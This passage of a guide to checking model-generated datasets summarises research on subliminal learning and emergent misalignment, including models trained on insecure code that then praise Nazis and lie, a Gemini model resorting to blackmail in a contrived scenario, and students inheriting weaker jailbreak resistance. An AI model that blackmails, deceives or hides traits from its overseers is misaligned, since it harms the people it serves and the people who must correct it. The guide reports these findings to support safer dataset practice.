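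Other studies found the effect to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports it only with LoRA. The effect is still relevant because LoRA is common, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method behind the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used.

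The effect also depends on the model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes teachers made easier to jailbreak. Qwen students inherited 32% to 61% of their teacher's loss of safety. At most 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Llama students, even when 45% succeeded against their teacher. More strongly altered teachers did affect the Llama students.

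Using a different base model isn't a complete safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, examines two traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from various models. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the other companies' models. The date confusion barely changed when the researchers dropped the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned dates, but it disappeared when they kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with another model's. The two Gemini models have different starting parameters, so the researchers doubt that subliminal learning is the cause.

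### Narrow flaws that spread

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different effect, emergent misalignment, in which the flaw is visible in the data but the resulting behaviour goes far beyond it. They fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying it was insecure. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same kinds of data don't produce comparable misalignment, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause.

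A filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm isn't designed to flag a program that fails to check its input, because the flaw is technical and the harm depends on who runs the program. The request also affects what the model learns. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, they found no emergent misalignment, although Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1 when the test questions resembled those prompts. A filter that scores only the code can't take the request into account.

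Some of the data that causes the effect is easier to catch. Models trained on bad medical advice also become broadly misaligned, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) cites a study in which removing the examples that a safety classifier flagged reduced the misalignment.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built ten datasets designed to get past a reviewer. Each had 1,000 answers that shared one fault, such as making confident financial forecasts that conceal uncertainty. They kept an answer only if GPT-5 judged that a safety reviewer would not flag it. Someone reading the financial forecasts might well accept each one as harmless. But fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these datasets increased the intended faults and, to a lesser extent, others.

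### How much bad data it takes

Most experiments use far more bad data than a filtered dataset is likely to contain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples among the 6,000 used for training reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But a feature inside the model that the researchers associate with misalignment was already active when 5% of the examples were bad.

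Epifano fine-tuned a Qwen model on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then changed some of the bad examples and trained again. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions.

| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

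A filter with 50% recall would therefore have made little difference if the team had deleted what it flagged. The comparison is somewhat biased against deletion, because Epifano kept the number of training steps the same, so the model trained on the remaining bad examples more often. The deleted examples were also chosen at random, while a filter would tend to catch the worst ones. Still, a team that finds wrong answers in its data has a reason to correct them instead of just removing them.

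Mixing in good data can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On standard test questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. They still found some misalignment when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

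The 400 harmful texts left in the invented dataset make up 0.41% of it, far below any of these shares, so these experiments give little reason to expect those texts to cause broad misalignment. But the 0.41% includes only texts that are harmful to read. Insecure code or overconfident forecasts could make up a much larger share of the dataset without anyone having counted them.

There is also little evidence that ordinary released datasets cause either effect. In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher a trait or wrote the bad examples themselves to test whether the effect was possible. Chen and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by using 1,000 conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, taken from the public training dataset UltraChat. In all four models they tested, removing the conversations their own method flagged led to the least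 added misalignment on multiple-choice questions, with one tie. But the comparison with deleting the same number of conversations at random gave mixed results, and the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### What a dataset author can do

The easiest step is to name the model that generated the texts and to disclose any fine-tuning and the system prompt (the standing instructions it received). Anyone who plans to train on the data can then look up that model's known faults and check whether their own model shares a base with it. If the invented team used an ordinary chat model with no special instructions, the model has no planted trait to pass on, though it may have quirks like Gemini's mistakes about dates. If the team used a model that it had fine-tuned to play a villain, that matters more than the filter's results. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model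 itself for unwanted traits.

The more direct test is to train a model on the dataset and see how it behaves. Asking a language model to predict the result is a poor substitute. When Chen and colleagues asked leading models whether a dataset would increase a particular fault, the best model's predictions had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Their own system, which combines a language model's analysis of the data with results from earlier training runs, reached 0.80.

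Several choices determine whether the test could find a problem:

- The team should include the generating model's own base model if it can, since subliminal learning is most likely there, and use LoRA as well as any other method that users are likely to choose.
- It needs a comparison model trained on similar data from a source it trusts, because fine-tuning on harmless data also shifts behaviour a little.
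- It should test with the system prompt used in training. One of Nief and colleagues' students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 13% without it. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, and the last generation never mentioned owls once they removed the prompt, though the preference was still detectable inside the model.
- Some questions should resemble the dataset, as the Python-string questions did, and others should cover unrelated subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

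Epifano's test used 56 questions with 20 answers each. If none of the 1,120 answers were misaligned, and we cautiously took the sample size to be the 56 questions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5.4% on the rate of misaligned answers.

A behavioural test can find only what its questions bring out, so some researchers look for hidden traits without knowing what they are. Egan and colleagues have one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune the same base model on each. What the model learns about the tasks varies between datasets, but the trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time. Their method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it until the trait shows up in the model's answers. It recovered planted animal preferences in a Qwen model, but it always returns some change, so a person still has to judge whether that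 change reflects a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written prompt describing the hidden trait.

If a test finds a problem, further training on good data may only partly fix it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 training steps on secure code were enough to realign a model. Yet Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 good examples. Fixing the dataset before releasing it is safer. A team that hasn't tested a trained model can still release its data, but any claim of harmlessness should cover only people who read the texts.

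## Judge what published papers say about their filtering

Readers of a dataset paper rarely see the filter's log. They have to work out what the authors checked from a few sentences in an ethics statement or an appendix. The most useful details are the filter's name, version and settings, the number of flags, the number of texts people read, and any limits the authors admit.

### Eleven statements

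The table below compares eleven statements, ten of them from 2025 or 2026. They are a selection of strong, weak and unusual examples, so they don't show how common any practice is.

Four of the teams used a provider's filter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations between people and chatbots. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, filtered chatbot replies before showing them to study participants. Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, screened branching stories that GPT-4o wrote for six games. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier trained partly on text from a model behind Azure's filter.

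Three papers describe using a language model to check text. *StoryAlign* (2026) used one on human-written stories, *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) on transcripts before their public release, and *Bloom* (2025) on messages from an AI health coach. *MMRC* (2025), a dataset of conversations with chatbots that handle images as well as text, mentions screening but does not name a tool. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for stories, reports that its team chose not to add a filter.

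The remaining two teams built filters. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model, and *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of guards for AI systems that search the web and write reports.

A dash means that the passage about filtering gives no such detail.

| Statement | Filter, version and settings | Counts | Human review | Limits admitted | Claim |
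|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | OpenAI's endpoint, versions 005 and 006; provider's own flags | 54,427 of a million conversations flagged | Selected misses | Recall may be low | None that the text is harmless |
| Suh and colleagues | OpenAI's endpoint; flagged replies replaced until one passed | – | Report button; no reports | No filter is perfect | Filtering minimises exposure |
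| Xu and colleagues | Azure AI Content Safety; severity scores | 1,308 of 3,982 texts rated above "safe" | All content | – | "strict safety standards" |
| *Baszta* | Azure OpenAI; standard filter | 90% of self-harm requests blocked | – | – | None; the texts are harmful by design |
| *StoryAlign* | GPT-4o | No flags | 10 stories | – | No sensitive content found |
| *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* | Language model; criteria published | – | – | – | Approved transcripts are suitable for release |
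| *Bloom* | Its own classifiers, one for each of five harms | Error rates on 500 test messages | People wrote the test messages | Provider filters don't address health-coaching risks | Messages classed as harmful are rewritten |
| *MMRC* | – | – | For personal information | – | Harmful dialogues removed |
| *The Garden of Forking Prompts* | No filter added | – | Many rounds of annotation | Toxic content "still prevalent" | None that the text is harmless |
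| Yin and colleagues | Their own guard model | 79.4% of harmful test responses detected | People checked the test labels | May miss content outside its policy | Useful as one part of a larger system |
| Huang and colleagues | Their own guards | 41% to 61% of harmful output missed | When the guard is unsure | May lag behind new jailbreaks | Guards "effectively block" harmful content |

Of the four teams that used a provider's filter, only Zheng and colleagues name its version. A paper can also list concerns that its filtering does not address. *MMRC* warns that its 87,912 raw dialogues may contain misinformation, among other problems, but the cleaning steps it describes cover personal information and violent, offensive or sensitive content, not misinformation.

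*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* lists its filtering criteria, so readers can see that the language model had to reject medical advice but could accept graphic violence in a description of a book or game. The criteria don't show how often the model applied them correctly. Measuring that would require comparing its decisions with human labels.

### When the human review matters more than the filter

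Xu and colleagues give the fullest counts. Azure's classifier rated 2,674 of their 3,982 texts safe in every category, 1,182 low severity, 124 medium and 2 high. Azure's default settings would have blocked the 126 texts rated medium or high, nearly all of them for violence, which is normal in an adventure story. Xu and colleagues also read and approved all the content. Their claim of "strict safety standards" depends on that reading, because the filter gave about a third of the texts a severity rating above safe.

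A paper's account of its checks is more useful if it states what the checkers were looking for. *BELLS-O* specifies that they checked a sample for coherence, fit with the category and explicit harmful content. They did not check facts, such as the lethal dose of cough syrup, because they lacked the expertise. *Rushes* does not make clear whether its checkers looked for stereotypes, for example, or only for gore.

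It is also unclear what counts as one text. Xu and colleagues generated several wordings for most choices in each game so that players would see different text. By their formula, six games with 5,000 expected players each would need almost 14,000 wordings. Either a screened text often contained several wordings, or some wordings were never screened.

### Harmful text that passed Azure's filter

*Baszta* provides unusually direct evidence that harmful text can pass a filter. Its authors generated harmful requests in Polish to train their classifier, using a GPT-5 model on Azure under the standard filter. The filter blocked 90% of the requests for self-harm examples, so they used templates for that category instead. They still obtained 340 requests about crime and 272 about sex, and labeled 171 of those about sex as also involving crimes such as trafficking.

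If another team received those 612 texts, it could truthfully report that all of them had passed Azure's standard filter. They may have passed because they are short and contain no usable instructions. Azure's four categories also leave out non-violent crime, and Microsoft tested them in eight languages that do not include Polish.

### Why 110 selected messages don't measure recall

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* is the oldest of the eleven papers and one of the most candid about its filtering. Zheng and colleagues collected conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023 and ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on every message. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the endpoint flagged any message in it. By that count, 54,427 conversations, or about 5%, were unsafe. They kept these conversations in the dataset so that other researchers could study them. They also warned that "the recall of this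 API may be low" and that they expected the dataset to contain more harmful text than the endpoint had flagged.

The researchers found many potentially harmful conversations that the moderation endpoint had passed. In one, a teacher in a story asks a class of boys for a volunteer to be hanged. To test other moderators, the researchers selected 110 messages that version 005 of the endpoint had not flagged, and by hand labeled 85 of them toxic and 25 harmless.

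These messages show that the endpoint missed some toxic text, but not how often. Because the researchers chose only messages that version 005 had passed, its recall on this set is 0%, whatever its recall on the whole dataset. We also don't know what share of all the misses they found. Suppose every flag was correct and each missed message came from a different conversation. If these 85 messages were the only misses, the endpoint's recall would be 99.8%. If there were a thousand misses for each one they found, recall would be 39%.

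The newer version 006 had an F1 score of 0.36 on the same messages, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. That score isn't a fair estimate of its general performance either, since the test contains only toxic messages that its predecessor missed.

To estimate recall, the researchers would have needed a random sample of the 945,573 unflagged conversations. Suppose they had read 1,000 of them and found 20 harmful ones. That would suggest about 18,900 misses. If a check of the flagged conversations had shown that 90% were harmful, the endpoint would have caught about 49,000, and its recall would be 72%. Uncertainty about the number of misses alone would put recall between 63% and 80%.

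Zheng and colleagues also tried 50 jailbreak conversations on several models and counted a jailbreak as successful if the endpoint flagged the reply. The success rate was 16% for Llama 2 and 74% for Alpaca, an open model without safety training. The true rates could be higher, because a harmful reply that the endpoint missed would have counted as a failed jailbreak.

Researchers still use the tags from 2023. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses the dataset's 777,453 English conversations and argues that comparisons between the chatbots are fair because the same classifier labeled all the messages. Using one classifier does rule out differences between classifiers, but its recall can still differ from one model's text to another's, as Becker and colleagues found with a hate-speech judge. A chatbot whose harmful replies are subtler could therefore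 look safer than it is.

### Filtering replies for people in a study

In the study by Suh and colleagues, 283 people compared replies from two chatbots while writing a blog post, a story or a personal statement. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checked each reply before it appeared. When it flagged a reply, the system generated new ones until one passed. This can let through more harmful text than discarding flagged replies would, but the difference probably mattered little here because participants chose their writing topics from a prepared list.

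The appendix explains this process clearly but doesn't give the number of flagged replies, so readers can't tell whether the filter made any difference to what participants saw. If there were 200, readers would also want to know what those replies contained.

Participants could also report a reply by pressing a button, and none did. Each saw at least five pairs of replies, which makes at least 2,830 replies in all. If participants would have reported every harmful reply, the rule of three puts the harmful share below about 0.1%. If they would have reported only one in ten, the bound rises to about 1.1%. Both bounds are too low if harmful replies tend to occur in the same conversations. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had tested how often people press the button when they see a harmful reply.

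Suh and colleagues acknowledge that "No automated filtering system is perfect" and say they told participants during the consent process that inappropriate content might appear despite the safeguards. The consent text they reproduce warns of "unexpected or off-topic" content and explains what to do about anything offensive or distressing, but it doesn't mention a filter. This seems reasonable, since participants need the warning more than the technical explanation.

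A discrepancy about payment is more serious. The appendix says participants could stop without losing pay they had already earned, but the consent text says people who withdraw early may not receive partial payment. Someone upset by a reply might have continued to get the $10.

The same team checked more thoroughly for personal information. After an automatic scan of the participants' messages, they read all the flagged messages and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Also reading a random sample of the replies that passed moderation would have given them direct evidence of what the endpoint missed.

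### What filter makers admit

Yin and colleagues warn that BingoGuard "is not perfect" and might miss unsafe content that falls outside its policy, which covers eleven topics. They advise using it as a reference or as one part of a larger system, and say they did not build it for a variety of languages or dialects. A team that filters its data with BingoGuard should report these limits, because they also apply to the filtered data.

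The guard also misses harmful text within its policy. The researchers tested it on responses at four levels of severity:

| Severity of response | Detected by BingoGuard |
|---|---|
| Level 1 (low risk) | 19.3% |
| Level 2 | 75.2% |
| Level 3 | 95.2% |
| Level 4 (extreme risk) | 96.7% |
| All levels | 79.4% |

The low figure for level 1 is partly deliberate, because the researchers left that level out of the final training data for safe-or-unsafe decisions. It includes news reports and official statistics about harmful subjects, which many people would consider harmless. The guard also missed about a quarter of the responses at level 2, and these misses are harder to dismiss because that level includes general instructions for invading someone's privacy. A team that wants to rule out milder harm can't rely on the 96.7% figure.

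Huang and colleagues also publish their miss rates, but they give a more favorable impression in their abstract, where they write that their guards "effectively block" harmful content from spreading through a research system. The final guard, which checks the finished report, missed between 41% and 61% of harmful output, depending on the underlying model. The full system still blocked more harmful content than the same models did without it. A team that cites the paper should quote the miss rate for the model it used.

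*Bloom* comes closer to what the invented team needs for its health answers. Its researchers interviewed experts about how an AI health coach could cause harm, for example by recommending unsafe exercise or making someone anxious about their body. They then wrote a classifier for each of five kinds of harm and tested the classifiers on 400 messages of their own and 100 by ten outside researchers, whose examples were less likely to favor the classifiers. The system rewrites any message that a classifier calls harmful. *Bloom* reports how many messages were still classed as harmful after rewriting, but people would need to review the ones that passed.

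### Zero flags and ten clean stories

*StoryAlign* comes closest of the eleven papers to inferring harmlessness from a pass. Its authors had GPT-4o check all their human-written stories for sensitive content "such as violence or explicit material", and GPT-4o flagged none. They then read ten randomly chosen stories and found nothing sensitive either.

The missing step is a test of whether GPT-4o would have flagged such content if it had been there. Running the same prompt on 50 stories with violent scenes would have provided one. If GPT-4o had flagged 45 of them, the absence of flags in the main collection would be good evidence. If it had flagged none, something would have been wrong with the prompt or the script. The absence of flags is somewhat suspicious because fiction often contains violence. Azure's classifier found at least mild violence in 31.5% of the texts in *Rushes*, although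 those were action stories.

Reading ten stories isn't enough to rule out sensitive content in the collection. Even if 26% of the stories were sensitive, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The check also covered only stories written by people, although language models generated other data for the paper. This doesn't mean that the stories are harmful, but a reader learns very little from the check about whether they contain violence.

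### When a brief statement is enough

Many papers don't need this much detail. *TALES* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents play text adventure games, answers a checklist question about safeguards with one sentence, "The paper poses no such risks." Under the checklist's guidelines, many papers don't need safeguards.

Suppose a team asks a model for 2,000 short weather reports, and about one in 10,000 reports would be harmful. The expected number of harmful reports is 0.2. A filter with 60% recall and a 2% false positive rate would reduce this to 0.08 and delete about 40 harmless reports. If someone read 300 reports and found nothing harmful, the upper bound on the harmful rate would be 1%, far above the rate the team already had reason to expect. The best evidence in this case is the prompts, and if they were published, readers would learn more from them than from a paragraph about the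 filter.

Space and reviewers' time are also limited. A reviewer who demands a full filter log for weather reports has less time to examine a dataset of medical advice. Extra detail can also mislead readers. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text in sensitive fields, warns that good scores on its measures could create "a false sense of security" and make people less likely to look for other problems. A short statement that makes no claim about harmlessness avoids that risk.

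A brief statement is therefore defensible if the prompts make serious harm unlikely, readers can see those prompts, and the authors don't claim to have ruled out harm. It isn't enough for the invented team, because their model answered questions about health, money and the law. If a paper claims that its text is safe, limited space doesn't excuse leaving out the filter's name or the number of flags, because both fit in a sentence.

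Harmless prompts also don't prevent harms that appear only across many texts. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) studies stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for 236 countries. Its ethics section states only that "Ethical approval and consent were not required", which is reasonable with regard to human participants. But the study found cultural stereotyping across the stories, and the researchers released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Anyone who wants to train a model on the stories needs to know about the stereotyping.

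## Write an ethics statement that claims only what was shown

Suppose the invented team drafts this sentence for its paper: "The provider's filter ensures that our data contains no harmful content." The sentence doesn't name the filter or define harm, and none of the team's checks could show that every remaining text is harmless. The team needs a sentence that its evidence supports and that answers the publication venue's questions.

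### What three venues ask

None of the three venues below requires authors to run a moderation filter, and none treats a pass as proof that text is harmless.

The closest match to the team's situation is question B4 of ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when submitting to the main language technology conferences. B4 asks whether they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content, for example with a script or a manual check of a sample. A filter is therefore an acceptable answer. B4 sets no standard for the result, and the guidance notes that offensive content isn't necessarily bad, for example in research on hate speech. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. Question C4 asks for the model and settings of any existing software package, which would presumably include a filter.

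The answers are also published in an appendix to each paper accepted at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

The 2026 paper checklist for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has no question about offensive text. Question 11 is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It lists safety filters, for example, as a way to control the use of a released model, not as a check on a dataset. The only datasets its guidelines discuss are those scraped from the internet, for which NeurIPS asks how authors avoided releasing unsafe images. Question 1, on whether the paper's main claims match its results, is more relevant to the team's draft sentence.

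NeurIPS asks for more in its track for evaluations and datasets. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that every dataset must now come with a machine-readable file about its responsible use. The file's fields include limitations, biases, social impact, the presence of synthetic data, and any filtering steps. Leaving them out may be grounds for rejection. The invented team would describe its filter under the processing steps and put its estimate of the remaining harmful texts under limitations.

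ICLR, another machine-learning conference, recommends but doesn't require an ethics statement for papers that raise ethical questions. For the 2027 conference, the statement can be up to a page long. The suggested topics include dataset releases and potentially harmful insights, but not filters. In its code of ethics, ICLR forbids deliberately misleading claims and asks researchers to disclose limitations in full.

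ACL Rolling Review and NeurIPS both say they instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Some reviewers may still penalise a paper for admitting to 400 harmful texts, but its authors would be in a worse position if they didn't disclose the texts and a reader found them.

### Five levels of claim

The table shows how the team's sentence should read at each of five levels of evidence. The numbers come from the version of the invented example where the filter has 60% recall, flags 2,580 texts and passes 97,420. Other teams can substitute their own.

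| What the team can claim | Evidence it needs | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| It enabled a filter | Saved settings, and a test text that the filter flagged | "We used [provider]'s moderation endpoint, version [name], with its default flags." |
| The filter ran on every text and flagged a stated number | A log with a result for each text | "The endpoint returned a result for all 100,000 texts. It flagged 2,580, which we deleted." |
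| It knows the filter's recall on similar text | A test on harmful texts of the same kind, language and length, labeled by people | "The endpoint flagged 120 of 200 harmful test answers similar to our data (60%, 95% interval 53% to 67%), so harmful texts have probably passed." |
| People reviewed a random sample of the passed texts | A written definition of harm, random selection, and the reviewers' verdicts | "Two people read 1,000 randomly chosen texts that had passed and judged four harmful. We estimate that about 390 of the 97,420 are harmful, with a 95% upper bound of 890." |
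| People read every text against a stated definition | A verdict on each text, and a test of how much the readers miss | "A reviewer read all 97,420 texts, and we deleted the 320 that met our definition of harm. The reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted harmful texts, so about 80 may remain." |

Each sentence adds to the ones above it, so a team that reviews a sample should still report its filter and the number of flags. But it can skip the recall test, because the sample directly shows how much harmful text is left.

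A team that has read everything, as in the last row, can say that it deleted every text its reviewer judged harmful, but not that what remains "contains no harmful content".

If the reviewers find nothing, the team should still give the bound: "Two people read 300 randomly chosen texts and found none harmful, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1%, or about 970 texts." "We manually verified the data" would be misleading, because nobody read the other 97,120. A team that kept no record of its settings can write, "We generated the texts through [provider]'s API and did not record whether a content filter was on," which is accurate but weak evidence.

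### A full statement for the invented dataset

Suppose the team has completed the first four levels, and its definition of harm covers only the kinds of harm that its filter has categories for. It could write:

> We generated 100,000 short answers to everyday questions, some about health, money and the law, with [model and version]. We used the prompts in Appendix B, with no fine-tuning or system prompt. From November 3 to 5, 2026, we submitted every text in full to [provider]'s moderation endpoint, version [name], and used the provider's own flags, whose cutoffs are not published. The first run returned errors for 1,500 texts, but every text had a result after we resubmitted those. We deleted the 2,580 flagged texts, which left 97,420. In a separate test, the endpoint flagged 120 of 200 harmful answers that we had written (60%, 95% interval 53% to 67%). Two people independently read a random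 sample of 1,000 passed texts without seeing the endpoint's scores. After discussing their disagreements, they judged four texts harmful under the definition in Appendix A, which covers abuse, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and instructions for crime. We estimate that about 390 of the 97,420 texts are harmful in this sense, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 890 (Clopper–Pearson method). The reviewers caught 40 of 50 harmful texts that we had planted. If they missed the same share of harmful texts in the sample, the estimate rises to about 490 and the bound to about 1,100. We deleted the four texts and are releasing the other 97,416. We did not check whether the advice about health, money and the law is correct, look for private data, copied text or stereotypes that appear only across many texts, or test a model trained on the dataset. We advise against using the dataset to answer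 real people's questions or to train a model that will. Readers can report harmful texts to [address]. We will reply within two weeks and list every removal in the dataset's change log.

The version name should identify one model, such as the version dated 2024-09-26 in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*. The Clopper–Pearson method computes exact confidence limits for a proportion, and ACL Rolling Review suggests it for reporting uncertainty. If the team had read a larger share of the suspicious texts than of the others, it would also need to report each group's size and results.

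The full statement fits on a page. If there is less space, most of it can go in an appendix, with a short version in the paper:

> We deleted the 2,580 of our 100,000 texts that a moderation endpoint flagged. Reviewers read 1,000 of the remaining texts, chosen at random, and judged four harmful, so we estimate that about 390 harmful texts remain (95% upper bound 890). We did not check whether the advice in the texts is correct. Appendix A gives details.

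Some venues want part of this material outside the ethics statement. ACM FAccT (2026), a conference on the social effects of computing, asks authors to discuss the limitations of their methods in the body of the paper, not in the statements at the end. The filter's recall and what the reviewers missed would go in the body.

Even if the ethics statement is accurate, the team still has to decide whether it would release a dataset containing 890 harmful texts. The answer depends on who will use the dataset and for what.

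### Match the checks to the stakes

Three invented projects show how much the right amount of checking can vary.

In the first case, a team generates 5,000 explanations of arithmetic problems to test its own models and never releases them. Harmful text is unlikely, and only the team would see it. The team could write, "We did not check these explanations for harmful content because the prompts contain only arithmetic and we are not releasing the texts." That would also justify a "no" to ACL's question B4. Arithmetic errors are much more likely than harmful text, and a moderation filter can't detect them, so the team should spend its reviewing time checking the arithmetic.

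In the second project, 200 participants each read 30 texts drawn at random from a set of 600. If six of the 600 texts (1%) are harmful, about 27% of the participants, or around 53 people, would see at least one. A low rate of harmful texts left after filtering can therefore still expose many people. At a minute per text, two people can each read all 600 in ten hours, so the team has little reason to rely on a filter alone.

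If a chatbot writes the texts during the study, nobody can read them first, so the team has to check each reply automatically, test the system on likely conversations beforehand, and let participants stop without losing pay. In their checklists, ACL Rolling Review asks for the full instructions given to participants, including any warnings about risks, and NeurIPS asks whether the researchers told participants about the risks.

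The third project is a public dataset of 20,000 model-generated mental-health dialogues. A single reply that encourages suicide could do serious damage, especially if someone trains a support chatbot on it. If reviewers read 3,000 random dialogues and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that the full dataset contains no more than 20 harmful ones. Reading all 20,000 at two minutes each would take one person 667 hours. The team might do better to release only 3,000 dialogues and have two people with clinical training read every one, which would take each reader 100 hours.

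The team shouldn't automatically delete the dialogues that a filter flags for self-harm. Some will contain dangerous replies, but others will contain good advice for someone in crisis, which the dataset is probably meant to provide. The flags are more useful for deciding which dialogues the clinicians should read first. Because people are likely to train models on this dataset, the team should also test a model trained on it.

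*ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) lists psychotherapy among the high-stakes uses where research may immediately affect people. Under the guidelines, a high-stakes subject doesn't by itself call for a full ethics review if the researchers followed the rules, took the necessary precautions and described them in the paper. A detailed account of the clinicians' review could therefore save the authors and the venue some work, while writing only "we used a safety filter" would give a reviewer good reason to ask for more.

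### Content warnings, gated release and removal on report

These measures can reduce the damage from harmful texts that remain in a dataset, but none of them shows how many there are.

A content warning lets people prepare for the texts or decide not to read them, but it has no effect on a model trained on them. The warning also needs to describe the right harm, since one about offensive language won't alert a tenant to a wrong eviction deadline. If the team knows which texts are upsetting, labels on those texts are more useful than one warning for the whole dataset.

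With gated release, people must apply for access or accept conditions before they can download the data. This can keep out casual readers and some people who would misuse it. But approved users receive the same harmful texts and can pass on copies or train models on them. Gating also leaves fewer outsiders to find mistakes. The mental-health team has a stronger reason to gate its data than the team with everyday answers, because misuse could do more damage. NeurIPS requires authors in its dataset track to make accepted datasets publicly available, but it also lists gated access among the features of hosting platforms. Authors who want to gate their data should therefore ask the organisers first.

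Removal on report depends on someone noticing a harmful text and reporting it. If users of the invented dataset reported ten of its roughly 390 harmful texts, about 380 would remain. The people a text harms, such as someone it falsely accuses, may never see it. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or models they have trained. Version numbers and a change log at least let users find out what to delete. NeurIPS tells authors in its code of ethics not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment, but the code doesn't mention single texts removed from a dataset that is still available.

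### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with what the authors claim. According to Alikhani and Prabhakaran, a missing ethics section isn't a reason to request a full ethics review. When a reviewer finds an ethical problem, ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* recommends suggesting how the authors could address it. Often they can do so by reporting a number they already have, such as the count of flagged texts, or by using a weaker verb than "ensures".

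For a paper that does claim its generated text is harmless, these questions cover the main points:

- Which filter did the authors use, in which version and with which settings?
- Did every text get a result, how many did the filter flag, and what did the authors do with those?
- Which harms do they want to rule out, and does the filter have a category for each?
- What share of harmful texts does the filter catch in text like this?
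- How many passed texts did people read, how did the authors choose them, and what definition of harm did the readers use?
- How many harmful texts could remain, and would that number be acceptable for the intended use?
- Will people train models on the data, and if so, did the authors test for that?
- Where can someone report a harmful text?
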